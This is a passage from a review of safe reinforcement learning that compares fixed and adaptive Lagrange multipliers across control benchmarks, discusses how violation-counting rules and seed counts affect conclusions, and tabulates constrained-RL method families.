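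Kwon and colleagues first tried fixed values of λ from 0.3 to 1,000 on training tasks. Larger values reduced the return in all five environments. They also reduced the share of episodes over budget in the grid world DarkRoom and the two running-robot environments, but not reliably in the two navigation environments, where the share sometimes rose. The prediction covers only the next step, so avoiding a small cost now may lead the robot to a larger one later. The largest λ that preserved at least 75 per cent of the return ranged from 1 to 30 across environments.

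They then chose one fixed multiplier per environment based on the training tasks and compared it with the adaptive rule on new tasks, using the same trained networks and three seeds. In each pair of numbers below, the result for the fixed multiplier comes first.

| Environment (fixed λ) | Final return | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom (0.3) | 0.831, 0.832 | 3.47, 3.45 | 19.0%, 18.0% | 0.46, 0.39 |
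| PointGoal (1) | 0.150, 0.164 | 10.17, 9.69 | 13.7%, 13.7% | 4.43, 3.88 |
| CarGoal (0.3) | 0.484, 0.461 | 13.29, 11.80 | 18.7%, 16.4% | 5.06, 3.99 |
| HalfCheetah (0.3) | 220.8, 218.5 | 3.94, 3.59 | 18.0%, 15.8% | 2.25, 1.99 |
| Ant (10) | 274.4, 286.4 | 3.49, 4.08 | 17.4%, 18.4% | 1.78, 2.23 |

The adaptive multiplier reduced average cost in every environment except Ant, where it increased both cost and return. Most of the differences are modest, and feedback may not be their only cause. In PointGoal, CarGoal and HalfCheetah, the adaptive λ peaked above the fixed value, so the policy may have been safer because the penalty was larger. Kwon and colleagues did not test a fixed λ equal to the adaptive λ's average, which would have separated the two explanations.

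### Averages, counting rules and seeds

The choice of safety measure can reverse which method looks safer. In Ant, Kwon and colleagues also compared the adaptive method with a similar network that had no multiplier. The adaptive method exceeded its budget in 18 per cent of episodes and the other network in 36 per cent. Both had an average excess of about 2.2 over all episodes, so the adaptive method's overruns were half as frequent but about twice as large. The CSPO comparison reports only average costs, so readers cannot tell whether its overruns were frequent and small or rare and large.

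A method that does well under limits on averages may also do badly under other kinds of limit. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, train a controller for a simulated hybrid vehicle that must finish a trip of 3,605 steps with its battery near a target charge. The requirement applies to the share of trips that succeed, and is checked only at the last step. PPO-Lagrangian sustained an average success rate of 27.4 per cent. Their method, which ranks the trips in each batch by how well they met the target, sustained 75.4 per cent, with a return within 3.7 per cent of the optimum. Besides lacking the ranking, PPO-Lagrangian had to train a critic to predict results thousands of steps ahead.

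Researchers also count violations during training differently. Belouadah and colleagues measure the violation rate only after the first 30 per cent of training, while Zhang and colleagues report violations over the whole training phase for their ADRC multiplier. The later window leaves out the period when an untrained policy is most dangerous. Both counts also favour methods that leave part of the budget unused. With a limit of 25, a policy whose true cost is exactly 25 meets the limit, but sampling noise will push its measured cost above 25 in about half of all epochs. This may partly explain why CSPO exceeded the limit in only 13 epochs on Hopper, where its average cost was 7.1, but in 117 on CarGoal, where it was 24.0.

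With fewer seeds, an experiment can detect only larger differences between methods. With three seeds per method, the gap between two methods must be about 2.3 times the standard deviation between runs to be significant in a standard t-test. The threshold falls to 1.5 times with five seeds and 0.9 times with ten. In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison on a racing-car task, TRPO with an ordinary multiplier exceeded the limit in 64 per cent of training, with a standard deviation of 23 points. In a second table for the same task, the figure for this baseline is 87 per cent. The 23-point difference between the two results is larger than many of the differences between methods.

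### The method families side by side

No experiment described here compares all the families on equal terms. The benchmark tables above don't include shields or safety layers, and Wolf and colleagues used different tasks to compare a quadratic penalty with a multiplier. The table below therefore combines theoretical and experimental results.

| Family | What the designer must set | Feasible start | Computation per update | Guarantee | Effect of sampling noise |
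|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear penalty | A coefficient, usually through repeated training runs | Not needed | Almost the same as without a limit | None for the cost limit | The weight stays constant, but the cost gradient is noisy |
| Quadratic or exact penalty | A coefficient large enough to enforce the limit | Not needed, though a logarithmic barrier needs one | Slightly more, to measure the average cost | At the best policy, a quadratic penalty comes close to the limit and an exact one can meet it | A steep penalty makes the policy too cautious |
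| Lagrange multiplier | A starting value and step size, plus gains for PID | Not needed | Slightly more, often with a second critic | The average over training approaches the limit; the final policy does so only with modified updates | The multiplier keeps fluctuating, but errors in the violation largely cancel |
| Trust region or projection | The size of the trust region | Not needed, but recovery takes extra updates | High for CPO and PCPO, which use second derivatives | CPO nearly meets the limit at each update, with a loose bound | An unsafe update can look safe |
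| Action-level enforcement | A safe range of actions or a model, often with a backup controller | A safe action must always be available | A check on every action, including after training | Every action is safe if the model is correct | None if the risks are known; otherwise errors in the model can permit unsafe actions |
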